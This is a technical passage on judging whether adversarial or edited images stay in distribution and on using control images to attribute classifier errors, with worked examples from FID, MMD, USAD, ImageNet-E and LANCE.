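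*TCFG* (2025) draws on a proof that, for curved manifolds too, the tangent part of the score becomes negligible relative to the normal part as the noise shrinks. Scores from several points near a picture therefore reveal the directions across the manifold, and the remaining directions run along it. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) instead identifies tangent directions as those in which the score changes slowly as the picture moves. In the example, the score changes about a hundred times faster per unit of vertical movement than per unit of horizontal movement, so the horizontal direction is tangent and the vertical direction is normal.

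Both methods have trouble with images off the manifold, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to test. *Be Tangential to Manifold* notes that, without added noise, a model has usually learned the score poorly there. Adding noise brings the image into a range the model has learned, but noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation also hides the perturbation. It is safer to estimate the directions at the unaltered original and then split the perturbation along them.

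*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the tangent directions from generated pictures, without computing how the score changes. It makes many slightly different copies of the noise that produces a picture and generates a new picture from each. It then subtracts the original picture from the new ones and finds the main directions in which the differences vary. If P is the projection onto those directions, the tangent share of a perturbation δ is ‖Pδ‖²/‖δ‖².

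They also prove a limit on the error of the estimated directions. The error grows with the size of the changes to the noise, with the curvature of the manifold, and with how far generated pictures stray from it. It shrinks when the changes to the noise move the pictures further along the manifold. An evaluator also needs enough samples, because a hundred altered copies can reveal at most 99 directions, and any tangent directions they miss will count as off-manifold.

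Zhang and colleagues designed their method for image editing, so anyone using it on attacks should first test it on changes already known to stay on or leave the manifold, such as a small rotation and random noise. The estimated manifold also depends on the diffusion model's training images, which may differ from the evaluator's reference distribution.

### Real photographs that look off-manifold

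A real photograph can be further from a learned manifold than an attack moves the photograph. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues reconstructed unaltered test images at an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, while an ordinary attack moved them by about 0.3. If the attack is at right angles to both the manifold and the existing error, the distance rises from 7.88 to √(7.88² + 0.3²), or about 7.886, an increase that no threshold on distance would detect. For ImageNet, the average distance was 38.8, and attacks moved images by about 0.15. The appendix that reports these distances also gives squared errors, which imply smaller distances of about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet, but these still exceed the size of the attacks.

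Some of this error comes from ordinary photography. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses distort pictures in different ways and compression leaves traces, so it is hard to tell whether a given photograph is on the manifold.

Rare content is a harder problem, because a learned manifold tends to treat small variation as noise. Suppose one direction in pixel space records a veterinary cone around a dog's neck, with a value of 1 in one photograph in 10,000 and 0 in the rest. The standard deviation along that direction is 0.01. Sensor noise in another direction can have the same standard deviation, and a method that keeps only the most variable directions will drop both. *MAD* (Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria, 2025) uses such a rule to generate pictures, shrinking small variations toward zero and leaving large ones mostly intact. This is sensible for a model trained on noisy data,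 but as a test of real photographs it could reject the dog with the cone.

The theory of diffusion models gives little reason to trust them on rare images. Farghly and colleagues show that these models can follow a manifold without being given its shape, but their main result assumes that the data have a minimum density everywhere on it. They also show that the same training points can fit several manifolds, and that the way a model smooths between the points determines which one it follows. Where examples are sparse, whether a new photograph counts as on the manifold therefore depends on how the model smooths.

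An evaluator can check whether the test rejects unaltered photographs of rare scenes by measuring the distance from the manifold of photographs that the model did not train on, with rare scenes as a separate group. Suppose a distance threshold rejects 5% of ordinary validation photographs but 40% of unaltered photographs of dogs wearing cones. If an attacked picture of such a dog exceeds the threshold, that is weak evidence that the attack moved it off the manifold. The evaluator should compare the attacked picture's distance with that of the original photograph.

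## Testing whether a set of images has shifted

"Out of distribution" has a clearer meaning for a set of images than for a single image, because a distribution describes how often different kinds of images occur, and a single image has no frequencies to compare. Suppose 2% of the photographs in a reference collection show snow. A photograph of a husky in snow could easily have come from that collection. A random sample of 200 photographs from the collection would include about four with snow. If 40 of 200 test images show snow, chance is not a plausible explanation, even though each of the 40 may be an ordinary photograph.

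"Distribution shift" in a single image usually means that the image exceeds a threshold on some measure of strangeness. Real but rare photographs, such as the dog in a veterinary cone, can exceed it too. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) separates window-level tests, which compare a batch of images with a reference set, from sample-level scores, which rate each image independently.

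A set can also differ from the reference only in how common each class is, which *MAGDiff* (2023) calls "label shift". Attacks can easily cause this. If an attack works more often on dogs than on cars, dogs will be overrepresented among its successes, and a test could detect that even if the images were unaltered. The reference images should therefore have the same class proportions as the attacked ones.

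### The Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the most common measure of how far apart two sets of images are. A feature network, usually an ImageNet classifier called Inception, turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The calculation then uses only the mean and covariance of the vectors in each set:

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

Here μ and ν are the two mean vectors, and A and B are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10.

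An FID of zero doesn't prove that two sets have the same distribution. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has the same mean and standard deviation as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the FID between them is zero. The formula would be an exact distance between distributions if the features were Gaussian, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that Inception features of standard datasets fail tests for being Gaussian.

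The FID also depends on the number of images. Two samples from the same source differ slightly by chance in their means and covariances, which raises the FID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and got an FID of about 8.1 with 10,000 images, although the distance should be close to zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for Gaussian features the bias can grow in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. They also cite an artificial example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order.

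Using the same number of images for every comparison doesn't fully solve this, because the bias also depends on which generator made the images, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They propose extrapolating to an infinite number of images. In a simple version, an evaluator computes the FID on two thirds of the images, doubles it, and subtracts the FID of the remaining third. For example, if the true distance is 5 and the bias is 30,000/n for n images, a set of 30,000 gives estimates of 6.5 from 20,000 images and 8 from the other 10,000, and 2 × 6.5 − 8 = 5.

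The choice of feature network also changes the result, because the distance leaves out any difference the network ignores. Resizing the same images differently can shift the FID by several points, according to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*. An FID report should therefore name the network, the resizing method and the number of images. It should also give a baseline, the FID between two unaltered sets of the same size. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of microscope images, matches sample sizes between each comparison and its reference for this reason.

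### Two-sample tests and single-image scores

The FID alone doesn't tell an evaluator whether chance could explain the distance between two sets. A two-sample test does, by starting from the assumption that both sets come from one distribution. A common statistic for such tests is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

The function κ scores how similar two feature vectors are. The first two averages cover pairs within each set, and the third covers pairs with one image from each set. If the averages are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.45, the result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.14. Computing this result on Inception features gives the kernel inception distance, whose average value does not depend on sample size.

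A permutation test estimates how large the statistic would be by chance. It pools all the images, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the statistic, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator rejects the assumption that both sets come from the same distribution, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Out-of-distribution scores rate single images, often from the classifier's own output. Before computing probabilities, a classifier gives each class a raw score zᵢ. The simplest out-of-distribution score is the highest class probability, with a low value counting as suspicious. The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

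E(x) = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

A higher energy is more suspicious. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image raw scores of 10, 2 and 0 and another image 3, −5 and −7. The highest probability is 99.96% for both because the differences between the scores are the same, but the energies are about −10 and −3. The energy score therefore reflects how strongly the image activates any class at all, which the highest probability does not.

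Such scores measure the classifier's response, and a classifier can assign high confidence to an image that resembles no photograph. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested the highest-probability score on CLIP-style models. They measured the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the score's AUC ranged from 58.3% to 99.98%, depending on the dataset, model and attack.

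Single-image scores can also be used to compare two sets of images. For any cut-off, each set has some share of images that score below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between these two shares over all possible cut-offs. If 30% of reference images and 55% of attacked images have a confidence below 0.8, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.25.

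### Separating a harmless shift from an attack

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD mainly detects a change in the features' average position, whereas attacks often change how spread out the features are and how much they move when noise is added. It introduces one statistic for the spread and another for the movement under noise, both using features from a late layer of the classifier under attack.

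The first statistic, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the features of the two image sets are. The similarity function used here gives each image a similarity of 1 to itself, so the variance of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. If that average is 0.40 for clean images and 0.55 for attacked ones, the variances are 0.60 and 0.45. The statistic is their squared difference, 0.0225, so it increases whether an attack draws the features together or scatters them.

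The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how stable an image's features are under noise. The program adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary in a covariance matrix. Attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable. The program then uses MMD to compare the matrices from the two sets. USAD combines both statistics, allowing for their correlation, and sets its threshold with a permutation test.

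Neither statistic is specific to attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested both statistics on an ordinary shift using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They compared batches of 50 images with reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attacked batches were CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged, strict threshold | Attacked batches flagged, strict threshold | Attacked batches flagged when the threshold flags 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches |
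|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

The strict threshold tolerates no shift, so it flags CIFAR-10.1 somewhat too often. Raising it until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are flagged loses almost no detections. Two real shifts can therefore differ so much in size that a test on 50 images separates them almost perfectly.

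The test might not distinguish attacks from fog or heavy blur, which could change the same features as much as the attack did. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to shifts like the one in CIFAR-10.1, and "harmless" here means that nobody attacked the photographs. The statistics don't use the correct labels, so they can't measure how many images the classifier gets wrong. A classifier could lose accuracy on a batch that passes the test or stay accurate on one that fails.

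Every image in the attacked batches was attacked, which makes detection easier. In another experiment, with perturbations limited to 8/255, Zhou and colleagues mixed attacked and clean images. When 10% of the images were attacked, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When 1% were attacked, it flagged only 6.7% of batches of 1,000, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Halving the attacked share requires roughly four times as many images for the same power, and enlarging the batch helps less and less unless the reference set also grows. A set that passes can therefore still contain a few badly shifted images.

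### Asking people whether a set looks altered

Fazlija and colleagues ran a human version of a two-sample test. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from one of six unrestricted attacks on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). To pass as unmodified, an attack's images needed an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for the unaltered photographs. They based this margin on how much the average rating for unaltered photographs varied in simulated samples from their first three experiments.

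| Attack | How it alters the image | Average rating, altered | Average rating, originals | Gap | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Samples from a generative model kept close to the original's meaning | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% |
| Adversarial Content Attack | Shifts a diffusion model's latent code | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% |
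| DiffAttack | Shifts a latent code while preserving the image's structure | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions from colour hints | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours segments with colours typical of such objects | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% |

None of the six methods passed, and even the smallest gap, 1.11, is more than five times the margin. Newer and more complex methods weren't always harder to spot. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model.

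The result applies to the images these attacks made against one classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that such a classifier may force an attack to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. The same attacks might be less obvious against a less robust classifier.

GPT-4o worked as a first screen for rejecting attacks but not for approving them, since it gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50. An evaluator can reasonably put off paying for a human study if GPT-4o rates an attack's images as obviously modified, but the study is still necessary if it rates them as real.

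The study also compared people's ratings with a Fréchet distance computed from the features of DINOv2, a newer network than Inception. By this measure, the images from Natural Color Fool, which people found the most obvious, were closest to the originals, at 147, and those from AdvPP were furthest away, at 1,865. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that automatic measures can't replace people.

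Sample size probably explains much of that reversal. The comparison used every successful image from each attack, which, based on the reported success rates, means about 2,735 images for Natural Color Fool but only about 241 for AdvPP. The bias in a Fréchet distance is much larger for the smaller set. The kernel distance, which avoids this bias, is 0.049 for AdvPP and 0.067 for Natural Color Fool, the same order as in the human ratings. But it is 0.235 for the Adversarial Content Attack, the second-largest distance, although that attack had the second-smallest gap in the human ratings. The conclusion drawn from the comparison therefore still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the Fréchet distances suggest.

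### Generated images differ before anyone attacks them

In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) pooled paintings by people with AI-generated ones, converted them all to CLIP vectors, and computed the directions in which the vectors varied most. The two groups largely separated along the first two directions, although the calculation did not use information about who or what had made each picture. The separation appeared across different collections, image generators and versions of CLIP.

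The difference between the groups also remained after conversion to greyscale and reduction to 112 by 112 pixels, but at 24 by 24 pixels the groups mostly overlapped. A simple classifier trained on the CLIP vectors of random crops was right 94.3% of the time when the crop's side was 40% of the picture's shorter side, and 51.6% of the time when it was 10%. The difference therefore seems to lie in medium-scale structure and not in fine texture alone.

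Asperti ruled out file format and compression as explanations because saving the pictures again as PNG files gave the same vectors. This is weaker evidence against compression than it seems, because PNG is lossless and preserves any traces of earlier JPEG compression. The reduction to 112 by 112 pixels is better evidence, because it removes much of that fine detail. The collections may also differ because their subjects differ or because museum pictures are photographs of physical canvases.

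An evaluator should expect the same problem with generated photographs as with paintings until a test shows otherwise. A test that compares attacked generated images with ImageNet photographs may detect only that the attacked images were generated. As with error rates, the evaluator should compare them with unattacked images from the same generator. Comparing the unattacked images with photographs then measures the effect of generation alone. The distribution checks reported for ImageNet-E and LANCE, two benchmarks of edited photographs, need a similar baseline. Subtracting one FID from another can't replace these comparisons, because FIDs don't add up. In the one-feature case, shifting the mean by 3 and then by 4 in the same direction gives FIDs of 9 and 16 for the separate steps, but 49 for the total shift.

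Distances in CLIP space are also easy to manipulate. Asperti made almost invisible changes to generated paintings, altering no colour value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes moved the paintings a long way along the main direction, in some cases across much of the gap between the groups.

### Attacks that target the detector

Many early attempts to detect adversarial images failed because of the same weakness. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that such images lie off the data manifold. Their detector measured how close an image's features were to those of training images in the predicted class, and how much the classifier's output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It reached an AUC of 85% to 93% on standard tasks.

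In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One detector, trained on attacked images, caught 98.5% of new attacks on handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attack's objective, the attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation size rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of detector caught only 70% of attacks at a 40% false-alarm rate, even though those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

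Detectors have improved, but they still do worse against attackers who target them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a small network on how CLIP-style models match an image to 70 general descriptions. After training on one type of attack, it reached an AUC of 90% to 99.8% on four others. Against attacks designed to evade it, its average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. This was better than four older detectors in the same test, but far below the 97% or more it usually reached on these datasets when trained on the attack being tested.

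Testing whole batches makes evasion harder. When Zhou and colleagues adapted an attack to evade variance discrepancy, that statistic's detection rate on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. When the attack targeted the combined test, the test still detected 81.8% of batches of ten and almost all batches of 20. The combined test detected only 44.8% of batches of 50 from a different adaptive attack. When that attack targeted a recent single-image detector instead, the detector caught none of the attack's images.

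An attack that evades a test may have removed only the part of the shift that the test measures. For example, a low FID is weak evidence of realism if the attack's objective included the feature network that FID uses. In that case, the evaluator should measure the shift with a network and a statistic that the attack did not use.

### Non-significant results and irrelevant shifts

A non-significant test doesn't prove that two sets are the same, because it may have used too little data to detect a difference. Suppose a small rating study finds a gap of 0.30 between originals and altered images, with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval, −0.19 to 0.79, includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes gaps far above the 0.2 margin.

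Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is larger than the margin. The attack passes only if the data rule out gaps above +0.2 and below −0.2. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between those two values. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.08 would pass, since its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.18.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference either, since a small study will usually fail whether or not there is one. For the six attacks, though, the difference is clear because the gaps are so large. The p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for each attack, so a test in the opposite direction would almost certainly have found a gap above 0.2.

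Zhou and colleagues suggest a version of their test that ignores shifts within an acceptable range. This would reduce false alarms, but passing the test would not show that a batch is close to the reference, because closeness would be the test's starting assumption. A test can support a claim of closeness only if it starts from the assumption that the batch is not close, as the equivalence test does.

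When a result is significant, the detected shift may still be unrelated to the classifier's errors. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shifts, includes a detectable shift that did not reduce a classifier's accuracy. In the earlier example of the dog in snow, a sensitive test could detect only the file compression, even if the snow caused every error.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a check for whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to distinguish reference images from shifted ones, and people label the images it most confidently identifies as shifted. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift counts as harmful. This requires few labels, but it shows only that errors are common where the shift is strongest. If the most heavily compressed photographs also have the most snow, the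 check gives the same result whether compression or snow causes the errors.

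## Finding the cause of errors with control images

An evaluator can separate the effect of snow from that of file compression by compressing the original husky photograph as much as the snowy version, without adding snow. If the classifier still labels the photograph "husky", compression alone was not enough to cause the error. The compressed photograph is a control image because it has gone through the same processing as the attacked image but lacks the change under test.

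### What each comparison rules out

A full set of controls includes four versions of each photograph: the original, a copy that the editing program processed without an edit, a copy with a random edit, and a copy with the edit from the attack.

| Comparison | What differs | What can't explain a gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original and unedited copy | The program's processing | An intended change of content, since neither version has one |
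| Unedited copy and random edit | The presence of an edit | Processing that both copies went through |
| Random edit and attack's edit | The choice of edit | Shared processing, and flaws that any edit of this kind would leave |

The edited and control images have to come from the same photographs. If the classifier originally got all of those photographs right, its accuracy can only fall, so even harmless processing will cause some errors on borderline photographs. The comparison stays fair because the control images, which are processed but not edited, have the same disadvantage. The evaluator should also record the classifier's answer for each image. If processing turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers changed.

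*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows how control images can change the interpretation of a result. It tested a model that judges whether a sentence agrees with a photograph, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 500 photographs, an editing program received one instruction to remove an object and another to leave the content unchanged, which produced the control. When the model answered before explaining itself, its answer changed for 9.4% of the removals and 3.6% of the controls. When it reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The gap is 5.8 percentage points in both cases, so reasoning first increased the rate of changed answers as much for the controls as for the removals. Without the controls, the increase for removals would suggest that reasoning first makes the model more sensitive to missing objects.

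The control works only for the set as a whole. The 9.4% is 47 photographs and the 3.6% is 18, but we can't tell from these figures which of the 47 changes came from the missing object. The program also has to fill a hole in every removal, but not in the unedited copy.

### ImageNet-E: new backgrounds for animals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes. Each photograph came with a mask outlining the animal. To edit a background, their program adds noise to the photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it in 50 steps. At every step, it puts the original animal back inside the mask, with a matching amount of noise, so only the background can change. A guidance term can push the background toward simpler or busier texture, or toward whatever makes a classifier go wrong. With the guidance set to zero, the program only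 adds and removes noise, which produces the unedited control.

The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Version | Accuracy | Drop from original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.69% | – |
| Noise added and removed, no guidance | 90.72% | 1.97 |
| Background pushed toward simpler texture | 85.39% | 7.30 |
| Background pushed toward busier texture | 79.34% | 13.35 |
| Random background from another ImageNet photograph | 79.35% | 13.34 |
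| Adversarial background | 62.77% | 29.92 |

Adding and removing noise reduced the number of correct answers by about 86 out of 4,352, while random backgrounds reduced it by about 581 and adversarial backgrounds by about 1,302. The noising step alone therefore can't explain most of the errors on the edited images.

The 29.92-point drop doesn't break down into 1.97 points for the processing, 11.37 for a new background and 16.58 for the attack, because these figures are differences between separate conditions. The adversarial version starts from the animal's own background and never receives a random one, so no part of its drop corresponds to the 11.37 points.

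Causes can also interact. Suppose that among 100 photographs, blur alone causes 2 errors, snow alone causes 8, and the two together cause 20. Blur then adds 2 errors to the original photographs but 12 to the snowy ones, so neither number is blur's share of the 20 errors.

The busier texture is a closer control for the adversarial backgrounds because it comes from the same program, starts from the same background and uses the same guidance setting. The gap between the two is 16.57 points. The match is still imperfect because the setting multiplies a different quantity in each case, so the same value may change the picture by different amounts.

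Random backgrounds need a different control because an animal in a new scene may have light from the wrong side or a seam around its fur, which noising and denoising its own background wouldn't produce. The evaluator could cut the animal out, fill the hole and put the animal back in its own scene. The nearest condition in ImageNet-E does this but also enlarges the animal as far as the frame allows, and accuracy drops by 2.71 points. That suggests cutting and blending do limited harm, although the larger animal may be easier to recognise, which would hide some of the harm.

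Li and colleagues guided the adversarial backgrounds with a different classifier, so the adversarial figure shows how well the attack transferred to ResNet-50, not ResNet-50's worst case. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) tested both transferred and direct attacks on 1,000 other ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 scored 98.5% on the originals, 91.6% on adversarial backgrounds made with the ImageNet-E method, and 2.0% on backgrounds that ObjectCompose's own method had optimised against ResNet-50 itself.

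The source photographs also affect the size of the drop. In the same rerun, busier backgrounds lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3.1 points and adversarial ones by 6.9, far less than in ImageNet-E. Malik and colleagues had selected photographs that several classifiers, including ResNet-50, labelled correctly and in which the object stood out clearly. A drop of 13 or 30 points therefore depends on both the classifier and the photographs used.

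### How close ImageNet-E stays to ImageNet

Li and colleagues wanted the edited images to stay in the original distribution, so that errors would reflect the edited property and not an unfamiliar kind of image. They scored images with the energy score and with GradNorm, which measures how much the classifier's weights would change if it were trained toward equal probabilities for all classes. This change tends to be larger for familiar images. On both measures, ImageNet-E's scores overlapped with ImageNet's more than those of the other datasets they compared.

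Images with random backgrounds had an FID from ImageNet of 15.57, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9, the cut-and-paste composites from *Noise or Signal*. The 15.57 doesn't cover the adversarial backgrounds, which caused the most errors. Images with resized animals had an FID of 32.59, which is better than the 50.64 for plain pasting but about twice the FID for random backgrounds.

ResNet-50 uses averages to rescale its internal features. Recomputing these averages from the test images often raises accuracy on corrupted pictures because it corrects an overall shift in the features. On the busier backgrounds, recomputing them changed accuracy from 79.34% to 79.33%, so there was little overall shift to correct.

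These checks make a large shift across the whole set unlikely, but they could miss faulty seams in one out of ten pictures, which could cause most of a 13-point drop while barely changing an average or a histogram. The unedited control gives more direct evidence about the cause because it measures errors.

Evaluators have to rerun that control for every classifier. Adding and removing noise lowered accuracy by 0.69 points for ConvNeXt-B and by 6.03 points for a version of CLIP. An evaluator who measured the effect on ConvNeXt-B and assumed it was the same for CLIP would blame the new backgrounds for errors that the processing caused.

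The baseline images also need every change except the one being tested. Before moving each animal to a random position, Li and colleagues shrank it to 5% of the picture to make room. Shrinking alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 21.26 points. Shrinking and moving together lowered it by 26.46, so the move added 5.20 points to the drop.

### LANCE: edits made through captions

An editing program that works from masks can change only what somebody has outlined. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) allows a wider range of changes by using language. One program writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium, such as "photo" to "painting". Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption. Filters discard captions that would replace the labelled object,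 as well as pictures that don't match the new caption. LANCE chooses edits without using the classifier's output, so it is a stress test rather than a search for errors.

The method produced 781 edited images from 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by context, such as dog sleds and hockey pucks. One control reconstructs each photograph from its unchanged caption, and another replaces a random word in the caption.

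| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP | FID from originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% | 0 |
| Reconstructions | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% | 13.6 |
| Random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% | 51.6 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% | 55.4 |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude from the reconstructions that the image generator doesn't cause the loss of accuracy. The edited images lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.85 points, while the reconstructions don't lower it.

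Part of the 5.85-point drop in accuracy may come from labels that no longer fit the edited images. Fifteen people looked at 50 of these images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 39 of the 781 images are invalid, a share nearly as large as the drop itself. ResNet-50 got 203 of the 781 wrong. If all 39 invalid images were among those errors, its accuracy on valid images would be 77.9%, only about 2 points below its accuracy on the originals. If none were, it would be 72.6%.

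The two sets also contain the classes in different proportions, because the method produced more usable edits for some classes than for others. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of swimming caps and 90% of hockey pucks right, whether or not the images are edited. Its accuracy would be 75% on a set with equal numbers of both, but 67.5% on a set with three caps for every puck. Pairing each edited image with the reconstruction of its own source would remove this difference.

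It is unclear whether the language model's edits are harder for ResNet-50 than edits made with random words. The reported percentages fit a set of 387 random edits. If the set is that size and the images are treated as independent, the 4.8-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 9.9. For CLIP, random words already account for 6.1 points of the total 8.0-point drop.

### Flaws that appear only during an edit

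A reconstruction can rule out flaws that the generator adds every time it reproduces a photograph, but not flaws that arise only when the caption changes. There is reason to expect flaws of the second kind in LANCE, because it edits a photograph using an input tuned for the original caption. The program tunes part of the diffusion model's input until the original caption reproduces the photograph, then keeps that tuned input and changes the caption.

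The rise in FID from 13.6 to 55.4 is consistent with such flaws but doesn't prove them. Turning a photograph into a painting should raise the distance even if the painting is flawless. The reconstructions also show the same scenes as the originals, so much of the chance variation between two small sets cancels out, and less of it cancels when the scenes change. The random edits are a better comparison. Their distance is almost as high, at 51.6, but ResNet-50 lost only about one point on them, so whatever raised the distance there did little to hurt its performance.

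Malik and colleagues tested whether edits meant to change only the background also damaged the object. They edited backgrounds with LANCE, then covered the background in both the original and the edited images. If the edits had left the object alone, accuracy should have been the same on both sets. ResNet-50 got 87.2% of the covered originals right and 71.9% of the covered edits, a gap of 15.3 points, compared with 12.4 points when the backgrounds were visible. Across seven classifiers, average accuracy with the backgrounds covered was 84.35% on the originals and 71.57% on the edits.

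This is good evidence that the supposed background edits also changed the object, so the drop can't be attributed to the background. It doesn't show that people would notice the damage, and the raters in the LANCE study gave the edits 4.5 out of 5 for changing only what was relevant. The covering may also be faulty. If the mask came from the original photograph and the edit moved the object slightly, the mask would cut off part of it.

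A higher FID also doesn't mean that a set causes more errors. On sets of 1,000 images, Malik and colleagues measured an FID of 88.51 for LANCE and 67.57 for their own adversarial backgrounds, but ResNet-50 scored 86.1% on LANCE and 2.0% on the adversarial backgrounds.

Other studies found similar side effects in newer editing programs. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), a request to change the weather in an aerial picture from cloudy to sunny also altered the cars. *DEAL-300K* (2025) lists edits to unintended regions, edits that replace almost the whole picture, and pictures returned without the requested edit. The last kind can mislead an evaluator in the opposite direction, because the measured effect will be too small if, for example, a fifth of the "edited" images contain no edit.

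A control image can also raise the classifier's accuracy. Malik and colleagues redrew backgrounds from a prompt that named the object's class, and the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose from 77.43% to 81.59%. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found the same effect on 20 classes from this collection, where another CLIP-style model's accuracy rose from 97.52% to 99.62%. The new backgrounds probably contained hints about the label. An evaluator who used such images as the control would overstate how much every other background lowers accuracy, so the prompt for a control shouldn't name the class.

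Removing the background can itself lower accuracy. Fathi and colleagues also tested a classifier built from a diffusion model, and its accuracy fell from 91.43% to 81.30% when they left only the object. An image with a covered background should therefore be compared with another image whose background is covered, as in the test of LANCE, rather than with an ordinary photograph.

### Stronger controls

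Several further controls can separate a change of content from flaws in the edit.

**An edit of equal size to an irrelevant region** can serve as a control. If the attack replaces the lawn beside a husky with snow, the control can replace the same patch with different grass. The program then fills the same hole and blends the same edge around the paws, but the scene stays ordinary. A patch in a far corner would be a poor control because it has no edge next to the dog. *DDxBasis* (2026), a method for explaining medical image classifiers, applies the same idea to a generator's settings. It compares each edit with the reconstruction and uses a step of equal size in a random direction as the control.

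Varying the severity of an edit helps test whether a property causes the errors, because more of that property should usually cause more errors. As the animals in ImageNet-E shrink from 10% of the picture to 8% and then 5%, ResNet-50's accuracy drop grows from 7.25 points to 10.51 and then 21.26. This supports size as the cause, but a smaller animal also exposes more of the area that was filled in after the original animal was removed, so the visible processing increases as the animal shrinks.

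The background results show the risk of testing only one direction. Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see against simpler backgrounds, but simplifying the background texture lowered accuracy by 5.33 points more than adding and removing noise did. Making the texture busier lowered accuracy by 11.38 points more than the noise did. If busy texture were the only cause, simpler backgrounds should not have lowered accuracy. Some of the loss may come from moving the background away from the original in any direction.

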